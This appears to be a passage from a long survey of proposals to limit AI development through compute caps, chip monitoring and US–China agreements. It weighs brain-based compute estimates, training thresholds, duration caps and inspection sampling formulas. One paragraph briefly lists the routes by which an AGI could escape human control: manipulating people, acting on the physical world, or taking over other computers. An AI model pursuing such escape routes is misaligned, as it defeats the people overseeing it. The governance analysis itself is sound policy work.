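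Most of these reasons support using the time well more than they support raising the ceiling. The main disagreement is over whether the time can be used well without stronger AI. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve the safety problem in a decade, but thinks that a billion honest AI researchers working at a hundred times human speed might do it in a few years. Scher and colleagues answer that early AGIs may not be honest or good enough for this, and that building better ones to help brings back the danger the halt was meant to prevent. They call the approach an irresponsible gamble. Kokotajlo concedes much of this and puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15 percent, but he thinks the other options are worse.

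The two camps disagree less than their plans suggest. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says the Plan A team is generally sympathetic to Plan S, and that the choice may depend on how long one expects a deal between the US and China to survive. Under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one member of the team wrote that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A." Neither camp expects its plan to be adopted soon. The MIRI team says the political will for its agreement does not exist, and proposes to build up to it in stages. The Plan A team gives something like its plan a 5 to 20 percent chance. Kokotajlo now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. An early step might be to make companies devote 80 percent of their computing power to customers, leaving 20 percent for research and development.

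### Older and narrower schemes

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty in 2023 whose main provision was a worldwide ban on training above an agreed amount of computation. Countries would also prepare emergency plans and negotiate the creation of an international agency to enforce the ban. In a companion paper, they combined such a cap with a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which Jason Hausenloy, Miotti and Claire Dennis had proposed the same year. MAGIC would be a secure laboratory jointly controlled by its member states, and the only place allowed to develop advanced AI. This would establish who may do the research needed to go further safely, which a cap alone does not. But it would put the most powerful technology in a single institution, whereas Plan A would spread it over several companies and countries.

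The "Compute Pause Button", which Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues proposed in 2025, is more a set of tools than a treaty, and any of the larger schemes could use them. The technical tools are tamper-proof limits on the computation a chip will perform and licences that a chip needs to keep working. Governments would also track chips and their users through the supply chain, control exports and cap production.

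| Scheme | Main limits | Who decides | How developers could lawfully go further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double cap (2025) | 10^27 FLOP for training; 10^20 FLOP/s for running; registration from 10^25 FLOP | The US at first, then an international agency | The agency raises the caps if that is safe |
| MIRI agreement (2025) | Training banned above 10^24 FLOP and supervised from 10^22; 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites; limits on research | A council on which the US and China each have a veto | The council agrees that superintelligence can be made safe |
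| Plan A (2026) | A rising ceiling on ability; nearly all chips in audited data centres; limits on the growth of computing power | The US and China jointly, each regulating its own companies | Both raise the ceiling together, then pause at expert level until superintelligence can be made safe |
| Treaty cap with MAGIC (2023) | Training banned above an agreed amount | An international agency and the consortium's members | Only inside the consortium |
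| Compute Pause Button (2025) | Limits built into chips; caps on chip production | Governments, through licences and export controls | With a licence |

### Computation, algorithms or both

Better algorithms can substitute for more computation, so developers limited in one can still advance through the other. The schemes differ more on this than on any number in the table.

Aguirre's caps apply only to computation. The computation needed to reach a given level of performance at recognising images has fallen 2.5-fold a year. Aguirre acknowledges that a computation limit would not be useful for very long if the same turned out to be true of the most capable models.

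Scher and colleagues would limit both for much the same reason. They assume that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, the low end of the range that Barnett cites. At that rate, after three years a permitted run of 10^24 FLOP would produce what had once taken 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than GPT-4 used. To keep the same protection, the minimum size of cluster that inspectors monitor would have to fall by two-thirds each year. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. A jump like that could make a safe-looking threshold dangerous with little warning, and a different approach to AI might need far less hardware from the start.

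Plan A heavily restrains algorithms but lets computing power grow. A good argument for this is that governments can destroy chips if a deal breaks down, but nobody can take back an algorithm once researchers know it. But a commenter under the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that a world full of audited data centres would be in much greater danger if somebody found a far better algorithm. In the same discussion, someone who had helped to produce the scenario preferred the reverse, known as Plan A\*, in which governments would severely restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve at whatever pace the remaining hardware allowed. They estimated that this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

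Whether to restrict research as well as hardware depends partly on how much better algorithms rely on large computers. Researchers often need big experiments to find out whether an idea works at scale, and another commenter estimated that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If that is roughly right, a tight cap on hardware would also slow algorithmic progress, and governments could do without most of the research ban. But the remaining 10 percent might include an advance as important as the transformer. The estimate is informal, so it is a weak reason to leave research unrestricted, though it is a fair reason to expect a hardware cap to achieve more than its critics allow.

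Those who would restrict research also disagree about secrecy. Plan A requires developers to publish their methods so that outsiders can spot dangerous ones. A critic in the discussion wanted instead to ban the spread of new techniques and station American and Chinese officials permanently in each other's laboratories. One of Plan A's authors replied that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another reply was that officials on both sides would then know of any very efficient algorithm, and either government could secretly use it. Secrecy would still keep the algorithm from terrorists and small companies.

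A research ban is also harder to check than any other part of a scheme. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies would notice a project with many researchers and chips, but that a new approach to AI might need only a few people and ordinary computers. The checks they propose also assume that people do the research. As AI systems take over more of that work, interviews and employment records will show less of it, and inspectors will have to look at what the chips are running.

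## How powerful a computer is too powerful

The training bans in these schemes start at between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. No proposer derived the number from a theory of how much computing power a dangerous AI needs, because no such theory exists. Estimates of that amount range from a 1990s home computer to one of the largest data centres in the world.

### A safety test for computers

Engineers can store uranium safely because they can calculate how much of it, in what shape and surroundings, would start a chain reaction. A programmer who writes on the forum LessWrong as jrincayc noticed that computing has no equivalent discipline, and sketched one in 2023 in *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* Its main tool would be a function with four inputs:

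AGIT(architecture, time, speed, memory) = true or false

The answer is true if a machine of that design, with that speed and memory, could turn into an uncontrolled AGI within that time. A function that worked for only some machines would still be useful, since people could keep to the machines it cleared. Nobody can compute the function today, so jrincayc guessed its value for five computers:

| Computer | Speed (FLOP/s) | Memory | Verdict |
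|---|---|---|---|
| Commodore 64, a 1980s home computer | 25 thousand | 64 KiB | Almost certainly safe |
| Cray-1, a 1970s supercomputer | 160 million | 8 MiB | Probably safe from an accidental AGI |
| Raspberry Pi 4B, a cheap hobby computer | 13.5 billion | 4 GiB | Unknown, but thousands together are probably dangerous |
| IBM's Watson (2011) | 80 trillion | 16 TiB | Probably dangerous |
| A top-ten supercomputer of 2023 | 60 quadrillion | 1,000 TiB | Almost certainly dangerous |

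(A KiB is 1,024 bytes, and each later unit is 1,024 times the one before.)

The claim that a Commodore 64 is almost certainly safe comes closest to a proof. To escape control, an AGI would have to manipulate people, manipulate the physical world or take over other computers. Manipulating people requires fluent language, and a typical vocabulary of 20,000 words would not fit in 64 KiB without compression. Manipulating the physical world requires some ability to simulate it. Even a cube of 10 × 10 × 10 molecules, with nine 4-byte numbers for each molecule at the start and nine at the end, takes 72,000 bytes, more than the Commodore 64's 65,536. But computer viruses have been taking over other machines for decades with very little code, so the claim holds only for Commodores that are not on a network.

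The argument for the Cray-1 is that desktop computers caught up with it in the late 1990s, so practically any programmer could have had that much computing power for a quarter of a century, and none has made an AGI with it. This is a fair reason to expect that nobody will make one by accident on such a machine, but it is much weaker evidence about what someone with a better understanding of intelligence could do.

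A computer's behavior depends on its program, unlike that of a lump of uranium, which depends on physical constants that anyone can measure. The function can return "false" only if every program that fits in the machine is harmless. A machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so the question has an answer. But 64 KiB of memory can hold 2^524,288 different contents, far too many for anyone to test one by one.

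The fastest machine in the table is 2.4 trillion times as fast as the slowest, and jrincayc does not know how to narrow that gap. Any legal limit would also have to be perhaps a thousand times lower than the dangerous level, because owners can network small computers into a powerful one. In a later post, *Use computers as powerful as in 1985 or AI controls humans*, jrincayc calls 64 KiB of total storage definitely safe and 2 MiB very likely safe. Few governments would consider limits this low, but they show how much computing power people would have to give up to be nearly certain of safety.

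### A mistake about LaMDA

The verdict on Watson relies partly on an error. Google trained its chatbot LaMDA at 123 teraFLOP/s (trillion operations per second) for 57.7 days, jrincayc reasoned, so an 80 teraFLOP/s machine could have done the same in under a year. But 123 teraFLOP/s is the speed of a single chip, and Google used 1,024 of them. Its paper *LaMDA* (2022) gives the sum, in which 0.565 is the share of the rated speed that the chips achieved:

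0.565 × 123 teraFLOP/s × 1,024 × 57.7 days = 3.55 × 10^23 FLOP

For Watson the time would be

(3.55 × 10^23) ÷ (8 × 10^13) ≈ 4.4 × 10^9 seconds ≈ 140 years

at full speed, or about 250 years if it too managed only 56.5 percent.

This doesn't show that Watson was safe, because running a trained model takes far less computation than training one. LaMDA has 137 billion weights, and a model of this type performs about two operations per weight for each word or word fragment it writes. Watson was fast enough to write nearly 300 words or fragments a second this way, and it had about thirty times the memory needed to hold the weights. It could have run LaMDA in 2011 if anyone had known the weights, but it could not have done the training needed to find them. jrincayc's view that LaMDA was close to an AGI is more doubtful, because developers have since released far stronger models and the forecasters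 quoted earlier still put AGI in the future.

### Estimates from the brain

The human brain is the only thing known to have general intelligence, so most estimates start there. The futurist Ray Kurzweil multiplied the brain's 100 trillion connections between nerve cells by 200 calculations a second for each, which gives 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s. The conclusion about top-ten supercomputers is based on this figure, though Kurzweil thought it might be too high.

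Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, made a more careful estimate for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. The main method counts the signals between nerve cells. A brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between these cells, and each carries roughly 0.1 to 1 signals a second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. Capturing the effect of one signal might take a single operation, but Carlsmith allows up to a hundred in case the biology is complicated, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

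Another method takes a part of the brain that computers can already imitate and scales it up. An old estimate for the retina by the roboticist Hans Moravec implies 10^12 to 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain, while neural networks that predict the retina's signals imply 10^16 to 10^20. Carlsmith gives this method less weight. Overall, he thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, given the right software, and less than 10 percent likely that it takes more than 10^21. One H100 performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, so 10^21 would take a million H100s, about the capacity of the Stargate Abilene data centre.

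A safe limit has to be below the minimum computing power that general intelligence requires. These figures can show how much is enough, but they are little help in finding the minimum. Carlsmith compares estimating the brain's computing power to counting the bricks in an old bridge to find out whether you have enough for a new one. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 is enough, but a better engineer might need far fewer.

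Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues for a lower number in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He asks what it would take to run an AGI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, about three years after the method for building one became widely known. He counts at most 10^14 signals a second in the brain and allows one operation for each. He thinks this estimate is far too high, because imitating nerve cells to get intelligence is like simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator to multiply two numbers. The real requirement might be 100 times lower, though he admits he doesn't justify that figure. He is 75 percent confident that one gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, which performs 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, would be enough.

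The estimate has some weak points. Byrnes originally thought that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes, which would fit in the card's 24. In 2024 he raised the bound to 100 gigabytes, which might not fit, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who is said to have memorised at least 9,000 books. A commenter on the essay objected that the card reaches its rated speed only on dense blocks of multiplication, whereas brain activity is sparse. Byrnes himself worries most that researchers will miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and compensate with brute-force computation, but he has kept his figure of 75 percent.

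Yudkowsky's guess is even lower. In a conversation that Byrnes quotes, he said that a superintelligence could probably fit a human-level mind onto a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if human programmers could eventually get AGI onto a home computer from 1995, perhaps after a hundred or a thousand years of work. Byrnes found no written argument for either claim. He doubts the first because a 286 can use only 16 megabytes of memory, which is probably too little to hold what a person knows.

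jrincayc calls a Cray-1 probably safe, and a home computer from 1995 was no faster. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's view, because jrincayc was asking what people might stumble on with today's knowledge, while Yudkowsky was asking what unlimited ingenuity could achieve. Whether a computer is safe therefore depends on how much people know about building minds, and a safe computer could become unsafe as they learn more, even if the computer itself doesn't change.

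At the other extreme, 108 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a median estimate of 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for an AGI five years after the first one. Byrnes thinks this is at least 3,000 times too high, though he notes that their definition of AGI was much less demanding than his.

### Running a mind and finding one

All these speeds are for *running* an AGI. Most proposals limit the computation used to *train* one, which nobody can calculate from a speed alone.

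Comparison with the human brain suggests that a surprisingly small computer could be too powerful. If a brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, it performs about 6 × 10^23 operations in its first twenty years. That is a thirtieth of the computation used to train GPT-4 and below the 10^24 at which the MIRI draft's ban begins. Sixteen H100s, the most the draft would let anyone keep outside monitored sites, could perform that many operations in about 15 months at full speed.

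Extrapolating from today's language models gives a far larger estimate of the computation needed for training. Byrnes points out that raising a person to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computation as a year of that engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, put the same ratio for AI at several hundred million. If the brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, Karnofsky's ratio implies a training run of about 10^31 FLOP, some 20,000 times the largest on public record. With the same guess about the brain's speed, the two ratios give training estimates that differ by a factor of more than ten million. Byrnes has no good explanation for the difference between the ratios.

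The low figure may leave out most of what it takes to build AGI, because a baby's brain already has a structure that took evolution hundreds of millions of years to produce. Nobody knows how to make a computer learn as efficiently as a child. Byrnes thinks a small team of programmers could find the necessary structure by trial and error. If he is right, the training caps in the current proposals would not prevent AGI.

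Another approach is to extrapolate from existing models instead of the brain. *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, assumed that AGI needed only scale and suggested, with great uncertainty, that 10 to 100 trillion weights might be enough. Training such a model would take 10^28 to 10^30 FLOP by the usual rules of thumb (about twenty words of training text per weight, and six operations per weight for each word). The estimate now looks dated, because models that speed up AI research already exist and probably took less computation to train.

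The estimates differ so much partly because each is the product of several uncertain numbers, and partly because they describe different things. Byrnes's estimate describes a great scientist after three years of refinement, and Yudkowsky's describes the end of a very long search. Speed is also a poor dividing line, because a slower computer with enough memory can still run an AGI, though a slow AGI is less dangerous than a fast one. If running an AGI at human speed takes 10^15 FLOP/s, Watson could run the same AGI at about a twelfth of human speed.

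### Choosing a number anyway

People who propose limits don't know how much computation is dangerous, so they start from models that already exist. In support of the MIRI limit, Scher and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models that anyone can download, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Neither has caused a catastrophe, so a new model trained by the same methods with a quarter of the computation shouldn't either. This method gives a level that has been safe in the past, which may be far below the level at which models become dangerous.

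GPT-4, trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, did no great harm either, so the draft's limit, which is about twenty times lower, includes a safety margin. Better methods could eliminate that margin. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) cites estimates that improvements made after pre-training can raise a model's performance as much as multiplying its training computation by 5 to 20. A model trained at the limit might then perform like one trained with 5 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the upper figure is the amount used for GPT-4. Progress in the training itself would reduce the margin further.

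A regulator can set the threshold above, at or below the best current models, and Heim and Koessler describe the drawbacks of each choice. A threshold above the best models covers only the models most likely to have new and unpredictable abilities, but it misses any danger in the models people already use. A threshold below them gives the largest safety margin but the most false alarms. Aguirre set his cap above the best models of the time, while the limit in the MIRI draft is below them.

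Lowering the threshold quickly increases the number of false alarms. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips for a training run costs about $70 million at 10^26 FLOP and $7 million at 10^25. At the same rate, a run of 10^24 would cost about $700,000, which many start-ups and universities could afford. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 81 of them will have passed 10^26. Most of these will presumably be harmless, but if a ban stopped them, nobody would find out which ones were.

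A computation threshold is most likely to miss dangerous models that are specialised. AI tools for biology, such as those that predict the shapes of proteins, generally use about a hundredth as much computation as a general-purpose model, according to Heim and Koessler. Their abilities depend much more on data quality. A dangerous one could easily fall below 10^24 FLOP, although the MIRI draft would still require approval for anything above 10^22 FLOP.

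A lower limit is not necessarily safer. In *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap*, jrincayc argues that an AGI that avoids harming other beings may need more hardware than one that takes what it wants, because it has more to work out. A limit between those two amounts would allow only the second kind. One commenter replied that an AGI built without knowing how to make it ethical would almost certainly not be ethical on any hardware. Another expected an ethical AGI to need less hardware as research advances, which is a reason to delay. jrincayc's argument is persuasive only if careless development has a real chance of ending well, and most supporters of a ban think it doesn't.

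### Whether computation measures danger

Even a well-chosen threshold would fail if more computation did not mean more danger. Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that this relationship is highly uncertain and changing fast. No government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP over any other number, and researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. Small models also often outperform large ones. For example, Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion weights, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion.

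That comparison weakens the case for a threshold less than it seems to, because the number of weights doesn't measure how much computation went into training. Meta trained the small Llama on about 15 trillion words and word fragments, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. Llama therefore took about a fifth of Falcon's training computation, although it has only a twenty-second of the weights. It also came out seven months later and benefited from better methods. The example shows that a fixed threshold goes out of date and that a well-made small model can beat a badly made large one, but not that a developer using the best methods of the day gains nothing from more computation.

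Hooker's point about computation after training has become more important since 2024. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI risk, argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that a model trained below a threshold could match one above it if it computes for longer on each problem. Lawmakers could count that computation too, but then whether a model was legal would depend on how people used it. A developer can also adapt an existing model, typically with less than 1 percent of the original training computation, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out.

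Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, because post-training usually added about 1 percent to the total and they did not expect it to move a model ahead by whole generations. That was reasonable in mid-2024. Since then OpenAI has put far more of its effort into post-training, as it did with GPT-5, and a law that followed their advice today would leave out much of the training that makes a model capable. Aguirre's cap is better in this respect because it also counts post-training.

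Defenders of thresholds accept most of the criticism. Heim and Koessler call training computation a "very crude proxy" for risk. More computation makes a model's predictions more accurate, which tends to make the model more capable, which tends to make it more dangerous, but each of these is only loosely related to the next. Still, computation has practical advantages over every other measure. A developer can calculate it before training begins, and a cloud company can confirm it without seeing the developer's code or data. A threshold is also hard to evade, because a developer who uses less computation with the same method gets a weaker model.

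They therefore recommend using computation as a first filter to pick out the models that regulators should examine. Tests of what those models can do would then determine which precautions to require. EU law treats large online platforms similarly. A company that passes 45 million monthly users must assess its risks, whether or not it has done any harm. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most computation, so new dangers will probably appear in them first.

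This is a good argument for a filter but a poor one for a ban. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) says that computation is too imperfect a proxy to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead, which is what a training cap uses it for. Heim and Koessler add that, other things being equal, a stricter rule should have a higher threshold. The MIRI draft does the opposite, since it would forbid training at a tenth of the computation that triggers only testing and reporting duties in the EU. Hooker's alternative, a threshold that adjusts each year to a percentile of new models, would not help supporters of a ban either, because it would rise as the industry grew and never stop anything.

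Their best reply is that the second stage of a filter may come too late, because nobody can test a model before training it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which sets out the Compute Pause Button, also argues that tests cannot find kinds of failure nobody has thought of. AI regulators have nothing comparable to the decades of accident records that aircraft regulators can draw on.

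The remaining disagreement is about how bad mistakes are. A false alarm from a filter means some unnecessary paperwork for a developer, but a false alarm from a ban means people lose a useful model. Someone who thinks the next tenfold increase in training has a one in ten thousand chance of leading to disaster will find that loss hard to justify. If they put the chance at one in ten, they can accept many false alarms, and therefore a crude measure.

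## Limits on how long a computer may run

A training threshold limits the amount of computation, which is speed multiplied by time. A government could also try to reduce that amount by limiting how long a computer may run. This achieves little without a limit on speed, although timing a job looks much easier than counting its operations. People also use similar words for rules that work very differently.

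A *duration cap* forbids any job from running longer than a set time, such as 30 days. A *duration trigger* imposes a duty, such as registration, only on jobs that run longer than a set time. A *minimum run time* is the shortest time in which a given computer could complete a forbidden training run. Regulators who use it limit the computer's size or speed, rather than the job's length, so that the run would take years.

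None of the main schemes relies on a duration cap or a duration trigger. The MIRI draft does rely on the minimum time a large run would take on limited hardware. It allows no more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites, and Scher and colleagues say the purpose is to make an illegally large run on unmonitored hardware "infeasibly slow".

### How long a forbidden run takes

The formula for computation, rearranged, gives the minimum run time:

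*t* = *C* ÷ (*N* × *s* × *u*)

An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. If it achieves 40 percent of that in practice, it does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. For 16 chips and a run of 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI limit, the time is

10^24 ÷ (16 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 5 years

A cluster of 750 chips does 3 × 10^17 operations a second and would take 39 days to do the same run. It would cost about $23 million at 2025 prices. The table gives the times for larger runs and larger machines. Its last row is for Colossus 2 running as a single cluster, so it gives an upper limit on what the site could do.

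| H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years | 5,000 years |
| 750 | 39 days | 13 months | 11 years | 106 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,475,000 (Colossus 2) | 28 minutes | 5 hours | 2 days | 20 days |

Lower precision shortens all these times. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers, which double the speed, and 50 percent utilization instead of 40, so they calculate that 16 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in two years instead of five. The time would fall to about a year on a newer chip that can train with 4-bit numbers but is otherwise no better than an H100.

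The draft rates a chip by multiplying its speed by the number of bits, so an H100 scores almost the same at 16 bits (989 × 16) as at 8 bits (1,979 × 8). This prevents a manufacturer from making a chip look slower by quoting its speed in a different format. But under this rule, the minimum run time halves whenever developers learn to train with half as many bits.

Newer chips would weaken the limit only if the rule counts chips rather than computing power. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so 16 of them could do in ten months what 16 H100s do in two years. Under a limit of 16 H100-equivalents, an owner could keep only six TPUv7s.

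Owners could also combine their machines. Ten groups with 16 H100s each could in principle do five years of one group's work in six months. The draft therefore counts chips that work together over a network as one cluster, though distributed training may make these clusters hard to detect.

### What a duration cap would miss

If a government banned all jobs longer than seven days, a cluster of 100,000 H100s could still complete a run of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than GPT-4 took. Preventing a run of 10^24 FLOP on that cluster would require a cap under seven hours. In seven hours, a laboratory with 16 of the same chips could do only about a six-thousandth as much computation as the cluster. A cap short enough to restrain the largest companies would therefore make small computers nearly useless for AI research.

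A rule based on how long a job runs also favors developers with more chips. If jobs longer than a week must be registered, a company with enough chips can avoid registration by finishing in six days, while a university that trains a far weaker model for a month must register.

These rules would have some effect on large developers. Under a 30-day cap, OpenAI would have needed about 80,000 A100 chips to train GPT-4, instead of the 25,000 that Transformer reports. That would have been a serious obstacle in 2022, but it is a small one for companies that now own several hundred thousand chips. They can also use the extra chips for other work after the run.

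*Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, which came out of a 2023 mentorship programme with Epoch AI, points out that developers also cannot keep speeding up training by adding chips. The steps of a run have to happen in order, and the more chips share a step, the more time they spend exchanging results. A real run on Colossus 2 would therefore take longer than the theoretical minimum of 28 minutes. Basing a rule on this difficulty would be unwise, since engineers at every large AI company are working to reduce it.

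A developer could also defeat a duration cap by stopping a training run and resuming it later. The computer saves the weights and a few other numbers, and another job continues from there, on different hardware if necessary. Developers already do this routinely. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) cites the logbook of Meta's OPT language model, whose engineers could not keep 128 machines training for more than a day or two before something broke. Members of EleutherAI, an open research group, said that OpenAI changed hardware partway through training GPT-4.

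A workable rule would therefore have to add up the computation used for each model, across every pause and every machine. The simplest unit might be the chip-hour, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that cloud companies already record for billing. At 40 percent utilization, 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 H100-hours, whether a developer uses 16 chips or 100,000. But a limit on chip-hours would cap total computation instead of running time.

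Duration rules would also catch much harmless work. AI chips run climate and molecular simulations that can last for weeks or months, and chatbot services run continuously. A government could exempt such jobs, but it would need a way to identify them. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, found no straightforward way to tell whether a chip is training a neural network or modelling the climate, and concluded that some chips would have to stay outside the monitoring system until somebody invents one. Developers trying to evade the rules could then claim to be using those chips.

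### How often inspectors would have to look

A minimum run time is more useful than a duration cap because it gives inspectors time to act. If a forbidden run would take 39 days on the largest unmonitored cluster and inspectors visit every 30 days, they will arrive at least nine days before the run ends. The longest safe interval between visits is the minimum run time minus the time a government needs to respond.

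Yearly inspections of a 16-chip cluster would leave about four years to respond to a forbidden run. A 100,000-chip cluster could finish such a run in seven hours, too quickly for any practical inspection interval. The MIRI draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any declared site within 12 hours of landing at an international airport, but the run could be over five hours before they arrived. The draft therefore requires continuous monitoring at declared sites and relies on the minimum run time only for the small clusters outside them.

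Inspectors cannot examine every chip in a country, but they can take a random sample. Shavit calculates how large it must be. In this scheme each chip saves a trace of the model it is training at random moments, on average once every ten days, and the trace stays there after the run has finished. An inspector who picks even one of the guilty chips can then find the evidence. The number of chips to inspect in each round is

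*s* = [ln(1 − *p*) ÷ ln(1 − *q*)] × (*m* ÷ *T*)

where *p* is the chance of success the inspectors want, *m* is the number of days between rounds and *T* is the length of the run in days. The term *q* is the chance that a chip picked at random holds evidence:

*q* = [*H* ÷ (*a* × *T* × *C*)] × (1 − e^(−*fm*))

Here *H* is the size of the forbidden run, *a* is the computation one chip can do in a day, *C* is the number of chips the owner has and *f* is the number of traces a chip saves per day. The first part of *q* is the share of the owner's chips that participated. The second part is the chance that a participating chip saved a trace between rounds, which is 95 percent if the rounds are 30 days apart.

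Shavit assumes a run lasting a year on H100s at full speed, monthly rounds and a 90 percent chance of detection:

| Size of forbidden run | H100s needed for a year | Inspections a year if the owner has 100,000 chips | Inspections a year if the owner has 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP (GPT-3) | 10 | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP (Google's PaLM) | 82 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
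| 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |
| 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP | 412,000 | (too few chips for the run) | 58 |

A larger run needs more chips, so inspectors can check fewer chips before finding one that was used in it. Shavit estimated that about 230 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year, could catch runs of 10^25 FLOP among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

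The world's stock of chips has grown much larger since then. With 50 million H100s, the rough estimate for late 2026, the same formula gives about 38,000 inspections a year for runs of 10^26 FLOP, which 38 inspectors could manage. For the MIRI limit of 10^24 FLOP, it gives 3.8 million inspections a year and 3,800 inspectors. That is not an absurd number for something this important, but a low threshold is much harder to police by sampling alone.

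Shavit shows that using fewer chips for longer barely helps someone hide a forbidden run. With half the chips, each inspection is half as likely to find a chip used in the run, but the run lasts twice as long, so inspectors make twice as many rounds. If the run would have used a tenth of the owner's chips and inspectors had a 90 percent chance of finding it, stretching it out indefinitely would reduce that chance only to about 89 percent. Using more chips for a shorter time makes detection more likely, provided that the chips keep traces of the run.

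Without such traces, inspectors who visit a data centre only occasionally might miss a short run entirely, as *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* warns. Traces let inspectors detect the run, but only afterwards, when the developer already has the model and may have copied it. Shavit's guarantee also applies only to runs of at least twice the forbidden size, because a trace is not incriminating until the run has passed the threshold. To stop a run before it finishes, inspectors would have to treat it as suspicious once it reached a fraction of the legal limit, and take samples continuously.

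### How long a run is worth continuing

Developers have their own reasons to avoid very long runs. Hardware and algorithms improve so quickly that a company that starts later can overtake one that started earlier. Sevilla and colleagues turned this into a simple model. A developer has a fixed budget and a deadline, and must choose when to buy chips and begin. If the computation that a dollar buys per year grows at a continuous rate *g*, a run that lasts *L* years up to the deadline yields computation in proportion to

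*L* × e^(−*gL*)

A longer run has more time to compute (the first factor) but uses older, worse chips (the second). The product of the two is greatest when *L* = 1 ÷ *g*, where *L* is the length of the run in years and *g* is the yearly rate of improvement. Hardware was improving at a rate of 0.281 a year, so the best length was 3.6 years. If algorithms also improve, at a rate of 0.541, the best length falls to 1 ÷ (0.281 + 0.541) = 1.2 years. If the developer's budget is growing too, there is even more reason to wait, and the best length falls to 6.5 months. Developers who can add new chips during a run lose less by starting early, and for them Sevilla and colleagues calculated a best length of 10.2 months in a May 2026 update.

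Epoch AI has since repeated the calculation with newer estimates, in which algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold. These give a longest useful run of 8.6 months, with a 90 percent interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. The training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and should reach that limit in about May 2027, though the interval runs from August 2025 to September 2029. Across a wider range of models, Epoch AI finds slower growth of 1.2-fold a year since 2010.

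*Empirical evidence against the longest training run* examined 95 runs and found that the longest had taken six months. That was consistent with every version of the model except the strictest, which at the time gave a limit of 5.4 months. But developers did not seem to be making the trade-off that the model describes. They used chips that were on average two and a half years old, and members of EleutherAI said that progress was too unpredictable to plan around. The paper concluded with more than 95 percent confidence that the model did not describe how developers had chosen the length of their runs. In reply, someone at Epoch AI agreed that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the drawbacks of a late release, but still expected the limit of about a year to hold roughly while progress remained this fast.

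If so, a duration cap of a year would restrain almost nobody. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018, and once runs stop getting longer, companies will have to add chips faster or accept slower growth. If they add chips, a forbidden run of any given size will take less time, giving inspectors less warning.

The argument also fails if a ban works, because a long run is wasteful only when waiting would bring better chips or algorithms. If an international agreement stopped progress in algorithms but chips kept improving 1.35-fold a year, the longest useful run would be 3.3 years. If a secret project could not get new chips either, it would gain nothing by waiting. It might be willing to spend 13 months on a run of 10^25 FLOP with 750 chips, or several years on a larger one. So even if no commercial developer would wait that long for a run to finish,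 inspectors could not assume that a hidden cluster was harmless.

If algorithms do keep improving, the five-year minimum run time in the table overstates how long the owner of 16 H100s would need to get a given model. Suppose the owner wants a model as good as one trained with 10^24 FLOP today, and the computation required falls threefold a year. The quickest way to get it is to wait about 19 months and then train for 11 months, which takes two and a half years in total, half the time in the table.

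### Limiting speed as well as time

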